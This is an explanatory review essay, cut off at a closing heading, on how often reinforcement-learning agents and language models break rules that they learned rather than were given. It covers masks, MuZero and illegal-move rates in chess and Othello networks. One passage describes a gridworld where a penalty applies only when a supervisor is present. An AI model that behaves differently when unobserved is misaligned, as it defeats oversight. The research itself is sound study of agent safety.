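# Does learning an environment's rules, rather than being given them, make agents break them more often?

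## What does it mean to be given an environment's rules, and what counts as breaking them?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, called its environment, and chooses an action. The environment might be a chessboard, a warehouse or an airline's booking system. Its rules, broadly defined, determine which actions are possible, what each action leads to, when an attempt ends and which outcomes are forbidden. Programmers can supply these rules in advance or leave the agent to infer them from experience. For example, the game program AlphaZero plans with the true rules of chess and Go, while its successor MuZero plans with a model of the game it learned from play.

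One would expect an agent to break the rules more often if it had to infer them. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what "having the rules" and "breaking the rules" mean.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a wheeled robot delivers parcels in an office building. The building has some locked doors, a staircase, and a file room with an open door and a no-entry sign for robots.

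The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, whether it holds a parcel and which doors are locked. An action is a single move, such as one step north. A policy is the robot's way of choosing an action in each state. An episode is one delivery run, from the charging dock until the parcel arrives, the robot breaks or time runs out. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task, say +50 for a delivery and −1 for every step. A cost is a separate number that measures harm, say 1 for each collision.

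Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from reward, usually write this down as a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward, the cost and a cost threshold d. The agent should then

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

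where r and c are the reward and cost at each step and E is the average over episodes. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued for keeping cost apart from reward on practical grounds. A designer who folds harm into the reward has to guess an exchange rate between parcels and collisions. With too small a penalty the robot learns to collide, and with too large a one it may learn nothing. *CRAX* (2026), a recent benchmark, keeps the same formulation. The threshold applies to an average, though. If d is above zero, a robot can satisfy the constraint and still hit things now and then.

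### Four degrees of access to the rules

The fullest form of access is an exact simulator, a program that reproduces the building faithfully. The robot can run a plan in the simulator, fall down the stairs there without damage, and try another plan. A procedure that compares possible futures in this way is called a planner. An agent without a simulator can fit its own predictor to experience, called a learned model, and plan with that, but the accuracy of its predictions limits the quality of its plans.

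A legal-action list gives the robot much less information. At every step the robot receives the moves that are possible in the building, so driving through a locked door is never on the list. Driving onto the stairs is possible, so the list doesn't exclude it. Designers sometimes also have software remove the impossible moves before the agent chooses, which makes the list a legal-action mask.

A written text, such as a building manual, can cover the doors, the stairs and the file room. But the robot has to read it, keep track of it and work out what it implies for the corridor it is in.

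The remaining possibility is that the agent learns the rules from experience alone. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes the pure case, in which the agent doesn't know the transition, reward, or cost functions and sees only the outcome of each action it takes.

Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, compared players given the rules as a simulator, a list of legal moves, or a text. They played hexfolk, a two-player strategy game written from scratch so that no language model could have seen its rules before. Hand-written players with access to the real game engine made no invalid moves, and the best of them, a search program, beat each of the others in at least 89% of games. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, read the rules as text and wrote their moves freely. About 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal. When the same models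 had to answer with a number from the list of legal moves, none of their decisions were invalid, because the answer format allowed only those numbers. They still lost most of their games to a player that chose moves at random.

Many real systems mix these forms of access. *ActSafe* (2024) assumes an agent that knows the reward and cost functions but not the dynamics, like a robot that knows a collision counts as 1 but not how far it will slide on a wet floor. Access is especially mixed for language models. One that plays chess was probably trained on many games and some rulebooks, whatever its prompt contains, so it probably doesn't learn chess from experience alone. Lucca invented a game to avoid this problem.

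### Invalid, unsafe and forbidden actions

If the robot drives at a locked door, it stays where it is. This is an invalid action, which the environment rejects or cannot carry out. Driving onto the stairs is an unsafe action, because nothing prevents it and the robot falls. Entering the file room is a forbidden action, because an instruction prohibited it, even though nothing stops the robot and nothing breaks. The environment carries out both unsafe and forbidden actions, and one action can be both.

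*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes examples of different kinds of rules in grids of at most ten by ten cells. An agent that moves into a wall stays in its cell. An agent that moves into water breaks, and the episode ends. In another grid, the short route to the goal crosses a tile that the agent should avoid. The agent loses 30 points for stepping there only if a supervisor is present, but a hidden performance score deducts the points either way.

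Whether an action is forbidden or invalid depends on how the environment is built. If management locked the file room, entering it would become an invalid action instead of a forbidden one. Researchers who study norms in multi-agent systems call this regimentation. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) contrasts regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, with enforcement, which responds after a violation, and notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) makes the same distinction and adds that regimentation may limit the agents' autonomy.

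Both arrangements can occur within one piece of software. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), language-model agents serve customers of a simulated shop or airline, using database tools and a written rulebook. The booking tool returns an error if the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but it accepts a booking that charges for the wrong number of bags. Similarly, in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, an agent can call an operation that is wrong under the operating policy.

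The difference matters most for an agent that has to learn the rules. A robot that tries a locked door loses only one step and immediately learns that the door is locked. Trying the stairs also reveals the danger, but it destroys the robot. Entering the file room may give the robot no sign that it broke a rule, and if the shortest route runs through the room, the reward even favours going in.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether agents could infer safety rules on grids modelled on those of Leike and colleagues. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, played three rounds of three episodes and rewrote their own instructions after each round. In one grid, pushing a box straight down into a corner earned a visible reward of 45 and a careful detour earned 43, while the hidden scores were 35 and 43. Agents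 that reflected on reward alone still pushed the box the wrong way in the last round, with a median of three dangerous actions over its three episodes. Agents that also received a single bit after each step, "dangerous" or not, had a median of zero. In another grid, the harmful item visibly ruined the rest of the run, and reward alone was enough. I take this to show that the agents could infer a rule when breaking it produced some visible sign, and that those given only the reward failed in the box grid because they saw none.

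### Ways of counting

A violation rate is a share, and it can be a share of actions or of episodes. The two can look very different. Suppose the robot breaks a rule on 0.5% of its actions and a delivery takes 60 actions. If the actions are independent, the chance that a delivery contains at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. For a job of 600 actions it is about 95%.

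That result depends heavily on the assumption that violations are independent. A rate of 0.5% over 60 actions means an average of 0.3 violations per delivery. If no delivery contains more than one, 30% of deliveries contain a violation. If violations occur only in rare deliveries where every action is wrong, the share is just 0.5%. Real failures tend to cluster. In the retail half of τ-bench, GPT-4o solved about 61% of tasks on a single try, and the chance of solving a task on all eight of eight tries was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and tries were independent, that chance would have been 2%. These task failures include more than broken rules, but the same arithmetic applies.

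The rate can also change during an episode. The formula then becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each action has its own probability. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) studied OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Averaged over 1,000 games, the probability that its next move would be illegal rose as the game went on and reached 7.1% at move 58, the last move the network can predict.

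How often an agent breaks rules also depends on when the violations are counted. An agent that learns by trial may break many rules on the way to a policy that breaks few. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended two measures: the average cost per step over the whole of training, and the average cost per episode of the final policy. On their 18 simulated robot tasks, an algorithm with an adjustable penalty for cost ended training exceeding the cost limit by less than 3% as much as its unconstrained counterpart did, but its cost per step over all of training was still about a quarter of the counterpart's. These figures are not quite comparable, since the per-step figure includes every unsafe step and the excess includes only cost above the limit. Still, the final policy's cost would matter to someone deploying the trained robot, while the cost over training would matter to anyone near the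 robot as it learned.

### What a fair comparison needs

An ideal test of how access to the rules affects agents would change only that access and keep the environment, the agent, the budget of training and computation, and the filter on actions the same. The choice of agent alone can outweigh every other factor. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), language models that read the same written rules of the board game Ludo made illegal moves at rates from under 1% to about 40%. A comparison also has to state whether simulated steps count toward the budget, because a simulator lets an agent try thousands of moves without making any of them in the actual environment.

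Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, came closer to this standard than most. Their agents worked through multi-step projects in which some steps were blocked, cancelled or already done. The study held the model, the task rules and the episodes fixed and varied how information about the steps reached the agent. One large model, Qwen3-235B, answering without extended reasoning, got 38% of episodes entirely correct when it had only the conversation to go on. The share rose to 84% when software issued an instruction each turn about what the state of the task implied, and to 98% when the software also blocked violations. Removing the sentence that forbids repeating a finished step from the brief lowered the 38% to 27%. Access to one written rule therefore raised the share by 11 percentage points, and the surrounding software added 60. Researchers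 who let the software differ between their two groups could easily mistake one effect for the other.

Such filters are easy to overlook, and they can make agents look more law-abiding than they are. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game with a mask that blocked most invalid choices, then removed the mask. On the largest map, the average reward fell from 40 to about 17, and the agents gave roughly 150 orders per episode to invalid units, in episodes of at most 200 steps. The same experiments show that agents can also avoid violations while achieving little. On a mid-sized map, agents that were penalized for each invalid order learned to give none, but they collected almost no reward. Similarly, a delivery robot that stays in its dock breaks no rules, so its violation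 rate means little without its delivery rate.

With language models, the filter is often part of the prompt. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that listing the legal moves nearly eliminated illegal ones, but that models given the list often skipped their analysis and chose worse moves, so the list changed how they played as well as what they knew. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) normally let models call a tool that returns the legal moves. When they removed the tool, Grok 3 Mini's score against a random opponent fell from 61.7 to 36.7 (50 means as many wins as losses), while o4-mini's rose from 73.3 to 86.7. In a separate test, they kept the tool but changed the board notation, and o4-mini's score rose to 95.0. A fair comparison therefore also has to keep the prompt's format fixed.

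Environments also differ in how they penalize invalid actions. In LLM CHESS, a model that fails three times in a row to give a valid action forfeits the game, while in hexfolk it loses the turn and plays on. A game that ends at the first violation adds only one to the count, even if the agent would have committed more. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese chess, deals with this by counting illegal actions that end the game separately from those the agent can take back and correct.

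## Do game programs that learn the rules make illegal moves?

AlphaZero and MuZero come close to a controlled comparison. Both programs were built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero (2017) searches with a simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator with a learned model. Neither program makes illegal moves, but a legal-action mask prevents both from making them, which limits what the comparison can show about learned rules.

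### How AlphaZero plans

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a simulator that programmers wrote. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. AlphaZero then improves on these estimates with Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time.

Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, starts from the current position, the root. At every position the search follows the move a with the highest value of

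Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached after move a in position s, P(s,a) is the network's probability for that move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has visited it, N(s) is the total over all moves from s, and c is a weight. The second term favors moves with a high probability and few visits. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the simulator computes the new board, lists the legal moves and checks whether the game is over. The network evaluates the position, and the search uses the result to update the averages on the way back to the root. After 800 simulations, AlphaZero chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one.

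The network learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself. In the notation of Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *MiniZero*, training minimizes

L = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual result, π(a) is the share of root visits that went to move a, and θ stands for the network's weights, which the last term keeps small. The network thus learns to predict who will win and which moves the search will prefer.

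### How MuZero replaces the simulator

MuZero has three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The prediction function f does the job of AlphaZero's network but reads a hidden state instead of a board. The search is almost the same as AlphaZero's. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as selection, expansion, evaluation and backup, with g and f supplying each new position.

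To train the model, Schrittwieser and colleagues took a position from a recorded game, encoded it with h, and fed g the next five moves that the players had actually made. They then compared the predictions at each step with the record:

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₖ, pᵏ) ] + λ‖θ‖².

The three terms in brackets measure the errors in reward, value and policy, and u is the reward the program actually received. Board games have no reward term, because the only reward is the final result.

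This loss doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board. Two different positions could share a hidden state if the same moves were best in both and the same results followed. The loss also has no term for whether a move is legal or whether the game has ended, so the model learns these facts only as far as they help it predict values and policies.

### The mask at the root

Schrittwieser and colleagues list three places where AlphaZero uses the rules in an appendix. The first is computing the position after each move, for which MuZero uses its learned model, g, instead. The second is recognizing the end of a game, so that AlphaZero can stop searching and use the true result. MuZero's search can continue past checkmate. Its training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the predicted value should stay the same from then on.

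The remaining use of the rules is to list the legal moves. AlphaZero uses this list to mask illegal moves at every position in the search tree, but MuZero masks them only at the root, where it can get the list from the real environment.

MuZero chooses each move at the root of its search, sampling in proportion to the root visits. Masked moves get no visits, so every move it plays is legal. A MuZero with random weights would play very badly but still make only legal moves. MuZero's violation rate in real games is zero for the same reason as AlphaZero's, and we can't infer from that rate or from the program's strength how often it would try an illegal move without the mask.

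The paper's abstract describes MuZero as working without any knowledge of the game rules, which is fair for the model its planner uses to predict the results of moves, but the program as a whole gets more help. At each turn it receives a list of legal actions. Its designers also gave it a fixed catalogue of chess moves that includes every legal one, and they extended its record of past chess positions to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. Legality hardly comes up in Atari video games, the paper's other test, because the console accepts any joystick input.

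### Illegal moves inside the search

Nothing prevented MuZero from considering illegal moves below the root of its search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games. They don't report how quickly or how completely it learns this.

The mechanism is sound as far as it goes. The policy target π comes from visits at the masked root, so it is exactly zero for every illegal move. If the network computes its probabilities with a softmax, the standard way of turning scores x into probabilities, the slope of the policy loss is

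∂lᵖ/∂xₐ = p(a) − π(a).

Training pushes down an illegal move's score in proportion to the move's probability, p(a). The push weakens as the probability shrinks, so the probability approaches zero without reaching it. Masking illegal moves at the root therefore also trains the network to give them low probability, which makes masks deeper in the tree less necessary.

However, a legal blunder that the search never visits gets the same target of zero as an illegal move. The network learns which moves MuZero tends to play, without separately learning which moves the rules allow.

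The search usually avoids illegal moves that have a low probability. Suppose an illegal move has a probability of 0.0001 and no visits at a position the search has passed through 800 times. With the paper's constants, c is about 1.3 and the second term of the selection formula is about 0.004. Values run from 0 to 1 and an untried move starts at 0, so the search would try the illegal move only if every legal one scored below 0.004. Other versions could try illegal moves more easily. The program of Wu and colleagues gives an untried move a starting value equal to the sum of its tried siblings' values divided by their number plus one. After four moves with an average value of 0.6, an untried move would start at 0.48.

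What happens then is harder to predict. The dynamics function trained only on moves from real games, which were all legal, so it has no examples of what follows an illegal one. The function g can't reject an illegal move as a real game would, and returns a new hidden state for any move it receives.

To examine these hidden states, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (where the first player to line up five stones wins) and three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. Even after training, MuZero's search contained illegal moves. In one Gomoku search tree, a stone was placed on an occupied point, and in another branch White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards were accurate for legal positions but blurred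 for impossible ones.

It is less clear how common illegal moves are, because Guei and colleagues counted only positions beyond the end of the game. The share of these positions rose as the game neared its end and as the search grew, for instance to 1,600 simulations. They seemed to do little harm. When White made five in a row after the game had ended, the predicted result did not change, and across 500 games the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. This was apparently because the program had been trained to treat a finished game as an unchanging state. It had no such training for illegal moves in the middle of a game.

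The decoder may have made these models more faithful to the board than the original MuZero, because it rewards hidden states that let one reconstruct the board. But the versions with a decoder played about as well as those without, with ratings of 1,089 against 1,000 in Go and 1,049 against 1,000 in Gomoku. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) likewise found that training MuZero to predict observations made its model slightly more accurate and left its behaviour much the same.

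### How far the model drifts, and why play stays strong

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero, which searches without a simulator, matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network did less computation per position. They trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but when they allowed up to 10 seconds in Go, it still played as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator.

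In Atari, by contrast, where MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move, longer searches helped only a little. Scores levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell slightly, which the researchers attributed to a less accurate model. The Go result is also indirect evidence about illegal moves. If long searches had filled up with impossible positions that the model overrated, more search time should have made MuZero weaker at Go. However, the result doesn't show that such positions were rare.

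MuZero also doesn't match AlphaZero in every board game. Wu and colleagues trained both algorithms in the same software, with 200 simulations per move and 600,000 games of self-play. They played about equally well in 9×9 Go, but AlphaZero was clearly stronger in Othello. One Othello move can flip pieces all over the board, and the researchers suggest that this makes the game's transitions harder to learn. If so, having to learn the rules weakened MuZero's play, but it couldn't lead to illegal moves because the mask blocked them.

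He, Moerland and Oliehoek (2024), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the model's errors more directly. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 10 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions they compared the rewards the model predicted, û, with the rewards r that the true environment gave:

error = | Σₖ γᵏrₖ − Σₖ γᵏûₖ |, for k from 0 to h − 1,

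where γ is a discount slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Predictions one or two steps ahead were close to perfect, but errors grew with the horizon, even when the agent followed its own usual policy. The researchers also ranked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely the sequence, the larger the error.

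He and colleagues then ran the search without the network's move probabilities, treating all actions as equally likely at first. To isolate the model, they also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. With the learned model, this search did far worse than with the true simulator in Cart Pole, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Breakout, though, removing the probabilities hurt the search at least as much when it used the true simulator. They conclude that the probabilities both speed up the search and keep it among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

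None of these three tasks has illegal moves, so the study doesn't show how MuZero handles them. It does suggest that the model should be least reliable for illegal moves, since they are the extreme case of an unlikely action and the model has no examples of them. Their low probability both discourages the program from playing them and keeps the search away from that part of the model.

Averaging gives further protection. Guei and colleagues found that in Go the error in a single predicted value grew with the number of steps the model had taken, but that the error in an average over 15 or 30 steps was much smaller, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. They write the average value of move i as

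X̄ᵢ = μᵢ + Δᵢ,

where μᵢ is the true value and Δᵢ the average error. If Δᵢ shrinks toward zero as the search grows, the best move still comes out on top. This is an assumption drawn from their measurements, and it doesn't hold everywhere. In Pong the errors stayed within bounds but leaned in one direction, so averaging barely reduced them. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. Averaging also wouldn't help against an illegal move that the model consistently overrated, which is the kind of error a planner tends to seek out.

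MuZero also encodes the actual board again after every real move and starts a new search, so an impossible position in one search may distort that decision but doesn't carry over into the next.

### Agents that predict which moves are legal

Later designers have made legality an explicit part of the model. *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that predicts which actions are legal. MuZero can rely on its move probabilities to avoid illegal moves because its search looks first at the most promising moves. Planners that explore more evenly need another way to avoid them.

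*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) applies the idea to games in which players can't see everything, such as poker. MuZero's original design doesn't cover hidden information, a gap that *SkyNet* (2026), an agent based on MuZero, also tries to fill. Kubíček and Lisý's program, LAMIR, adds a function that predicts a legal-action mask from the hidden state, and its dynamics function predicts whether the game has ended. Both functions learn from a simulator's labels during training, but LAMIR plays without a simulator or explicit rules.

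In Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of its games against a strong program that learns a policy and doesn't search. The win rate depended on the number of cards and on how LAMIR grouped similar situations. In a version small enough to analyse fully, LAMIR could represent every situation separately, and most of its remaining weakness came from errors in predicted rewards. That suggests it had learned the moves and transitions of this small game almost exactly. But the main results cover only win rates and losses to a perfect opponent, not how often LAMIR was wrong about which moves were legal.

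No published study appears to have removed MuZero's root mask and counted the illegal moves. This could be done in two ways, which would answer different questions. Removing the mask after training, as Huang and Ontañón did with their strategy-game agents, would show how well the network had learned which moves are legal. If the mask were removed from the start, the game would have to respond to illegal moves, perhaps with a lost turn or a forfeit, and MuZero would then collect examples of illegal moves, which its training data now lack.

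The closest result comes from another DeepMind program. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on written records of chess and three other board games. For chess, the model supplies the legal moves, the next position and the end of the game, both for the current position and for later positions in the search. The surrounding software discards output only if it can't parse it, so it would let through a correctly formatted illegal move. With 2,000 simulations per move, the program reached an estimated chess rating of 3,209, compared with 2,923 without search.

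Schultz and colleagues also found that the model's preferred move was legal in 99.9% of positions from chess puzzles and in 99.6% of randomly generated positions unlike any in normal play. The model computed the next position correctly in essentially all of the puzzle positions and 99.6% of the random ones. Even error rates this low add up over a game. If 0.1% of moves were illegal and the errors were independent, about 4% of games would contain an illegal attempt within 40 moves. At 0.4%, about 15% of games would.

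These figures still don't measure how often a model breaks rules it learned from play alone. The researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to annotate the 3.1 billion positions covered by the training data, and many of the examples listed every legal move. The model had to learn to reproduce the rules, but it learned from answers supplied by an engine already programmed with them.

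## How often does a network make illegal moves when nothing filters its choices?

MuZero's mask hides how often it would try an illegal move. Other researchers have trained networks on a single game or map and let them choose moves without a mask, so their illegal choices can be counted. The rates range from about one move in ten thousand to most moves, depending mainly on what the network trained on and how much the test differs from it.

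### Masks and penalties

Huang and Ontañón's resource-gathering agents provide the most controlled comparison. Each order an agent gives must name a unit by its square on the map, and usually only two squares hold a unit that can take orders. A random guess finds one of them 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

A mask replaces the score of each invalid action with a huge negative number before the softmax, so that the action's probability is practically zero. Suppose four actions have equal scores, so that each has a probability of 0.25. If the agent takes the first and receives a reward of 1, the standard update changes the four scores in proportion to

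(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

If the third action is invalid and masked, the other three have a probability of one third each, and the update becomes

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

The masked action's score gets no push in either direction, so the agent, unlike MuZero, receives no direct training on what is legal.

A penalty leaves every action available but lowers the reward after each invalid order, so the agent has to give invalid orders to learn which ones are invalid. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and no penalty. The table gives the average reward at the end of training, then the number of orders per episode that went to an invalid unit. Episodes last at most 200 steps, and a reward of 40 counts as solving the task.

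| Map | Mask kept | Mask removed after training | Penalty of 0.01 | No mask or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 34; 81 invalid | 40; 0 invalid | 30; 5 invalid |
| 10×10 | 40 | 26; 137 invalid | 0.5; 0 invalid | 0.3; 193 invalid |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17; 166 invalid | 1; 0 invalid | 1; 187 invalid |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17; 151 invalid | 0.5; 0 invalid | 0.5; 199 invalid |

The counts leave out other mistakes, such as ordering a worker to harvest in a direction with nothing to harvest. The mask didn't block those either.

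A small penalty worked as well as a mask on the smallest map, but agents trained with it earned almost no reward on any larger map. A penalty of 1 was too harsh even on the smallest map, where agents earned no reward. Masked agents found their first reward within about 400 training steps on every map, while the others needed 2,000 to 17,000.

The agents that lost their mask did much better than chance. Assuming episodes ran to full length, about a quarter of their orders on the largest map went to valid units, compared with 0.35% for random guessing. They had apparently picked up some of the rules as a side effect of learning which units earn reward.

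Huang and Ontañón also tried a hybrid, which chose actions with the mask but computed the update as if there were no mask. In the example above, this would lower the invalid action's score by 0.25, much as MuZero's training does. The hybrid solved the task on the three smaller maps and nearly solved it on the largest, where it learned more slowly. They didn't test it with the mask removed, so we don't know whether it would have given fewer invalid orders than the standard version.

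### Why penalties fail, and learning the mask

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for the failure of unmasked training. Imagine an agent that must walk along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". In the corridor "descend" is invalid, so each update lowers its score. The network uses the same weights for every state, so the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent hasn't reached yet. For a simplified network they prove that the probability of descending there is at most

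e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K grows with every such update. By the time the agent arrives, it may almost never try the one action it needs. The proof requires the network to represent the corridor and the staircase in similar ways, and in the deep networks they measured, the correlation between such states stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 throughout training.

This would explain why some penalized agents break no rules and achieve nothing. They learn that an action is usually invalid before they learn where it is valid.

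A mask prevents this suppression but leaves the agent dependent on the mask. To address this, Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents with a true mask while also training the network to predict which actions were valid. Their agents scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true one, while the performance of ordinary masked agents collapsed without the true mask. The tests used Craftax and MiniHack, two games of exploration and survival. The figures are game scores, not counts of invalid actions, and the study's definition of "invalid" also covers unsafe actions such as walking into lava.

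*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) also proposes learning the mask, which marks the actions that are permitted. A penalty combines a fixed fact, whether an action is permitted, with noisy rewards in a single number. An agent that learns the two separately can rule out an action after one clear rejection.

### Networks trained on records of games

Some networks learn a game without playing it, by predicting the next move in game records, as a language model predicts the next word. Every move in their training data is legal, and nobody penalizes them for illegal moves.

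Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the original Othello-GPT this way. Its vocabulary had 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc, with no information about how the squares are arranged. They gave it unfinished games that it hadn't seen and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. These moves were illegal 93.29% of the time before training, 0.01% after training on 20 million randomly generated games, and 5.17% for a network trained on championship games.

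Memorization can't explain the low rate. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the illegal-move rate rose only to 0.02%.

These rates cover only the network's first choice. A program that samples its moves by probability will sometimes pick a less likely one, so the 7.1% that Cao and colleagues found late in Othello games doesn't contradict the 0.01%. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models of different designs and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

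Chess shows the effect of the amount of training data more clearly. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 good-quality games between people or programs. They gave it the moves so far and the square of the piece that moved next in the real game, and asked where that piece would go. The answer was illegal 26%, 7.1% and 2.3% of the time, respectively. When they named another piece that could legally move, the rates rose to 34.5%, 14.2% and 8.1%. Those pieces often had no sensible moves, and real games contain few examples of pointless moves.

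Extra information about the board helped most when there were few training games. Toshniwal and colleagues sometimes added the type of the moving piece, such as "knight", to the training records. With 15,000 training games, this reduced the rate of illegal moves from 26% to 11.6%, even though the test games had no such labels. With 200,000 games, it made no clear difference.

### Random games and expert games

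Random games should teach legality better than expert ones. A network that predicts the next move does best when its probabilities match how often each move occurs in its data. If players choose evenly among k legal moves, the ideal network assigns probability 1/k to each of them and zero to illegal moves. Expert games contain hardly any blunders, so training on them does little to make a network like MuZero distinguish bad moves from illegal ones.

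But the Othello results don't isolate this effect, because Li and colleagues had about 112,000 championship games to train on and nearly 180 times as many random ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*. They trained chess networks of one design on random games, on games between people and on games played by the engine Stockfish. The table shows how often each network's first choice was illegal in unseen games of the kind it was trained on, and how often it failed when left to finish a game by itself after a ten-move opening.

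| Training games | Illegal moves | Games with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 3.7% | 62% |
| 2 million random | 0.9% | 56% |
| 10 million random | 0.14% | 26% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 3.6% | 76% |
| 8 million with Stockfish | 0.2% | 32% |
| 16 million human, from the site Lichess | 0.15% | 43% |

A network trained on 500,000 random games made illegal moves at almost the same rate as one trained on 500,000 high-quality games. The amount of training data mattered much more. The test may slightly favour the network trained on high-quality games, since random games presumably lead to stranger positions.

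The failures in the last column include false endings, where the network declares the game over too early. These also break the rules, but less strikingly. In a related test, where the network chose the moves for both sides and software corrected White's errors, the Lichess network failed in 29% of games. Only 3% of games ended in an illegal move, and 21% in a false ending. Many people on Lichess resign before checkmate, so many of the network's training games stopped early.

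The advantage of training on random games appears beyond the network's first choice of move. Balogh and Jelasity compared all the moves a network gave a probability of at least 1% with the full set of legal moves, and the two sets overlapped more for networks trained on random games.

In another test, a program played White and searched for legal moves that would lead the network into an error. Against the Lichess network, it succeeded in just under 40% of games that began with a familiar opening and 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. The network had looked reliable partly because its own good moves kept the game close to positions it had seen. The network trained on 10 million random games failed in 97% of games even after familiar openings, although about half of those failures were false endings.

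All 24 networks in the study made errors, including those trained to predict the whole set of legal moves at each step. This training gives a network much more information about the rules than a game record does. It reduced the Lichess network's rate of illegal moves from 0.15% to 0.02%, but networks trained this way broke down abruptly once games ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data.

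### When the network can see the board

All of these chess networks had to work out the position from the list of moves, so an illegal move could mean that the network had a piece's location wrong, even if it had learned how that piece moves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) removed this ambiguity by giving a 270-million-parameter network a full description of each position. The network learned from about 525 million positions labelled with Stockfish's preferred move, and nothing forced its moves to be legal.

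The network made no illegal moves in 2,000 positions of a familiar kind, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. Its training data excluded all positions with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three queens. In puzzles with such positions, 0.4% of its moves were illegal, compared with 2.8% in similar positions from ordinary games. The rate was about 3% to 3.5% in games that started with the back-rank pieces shuffled, and it reached 9.8% on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

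The training data contained only strong moves, so expert examples can evidently teach legality very well if there are enough of them and the network is given the position. But the labels came from an engine that already had the rules, as they did for the language model of Schultz and colleagues.

### Nearly perfect moves from a faulty map

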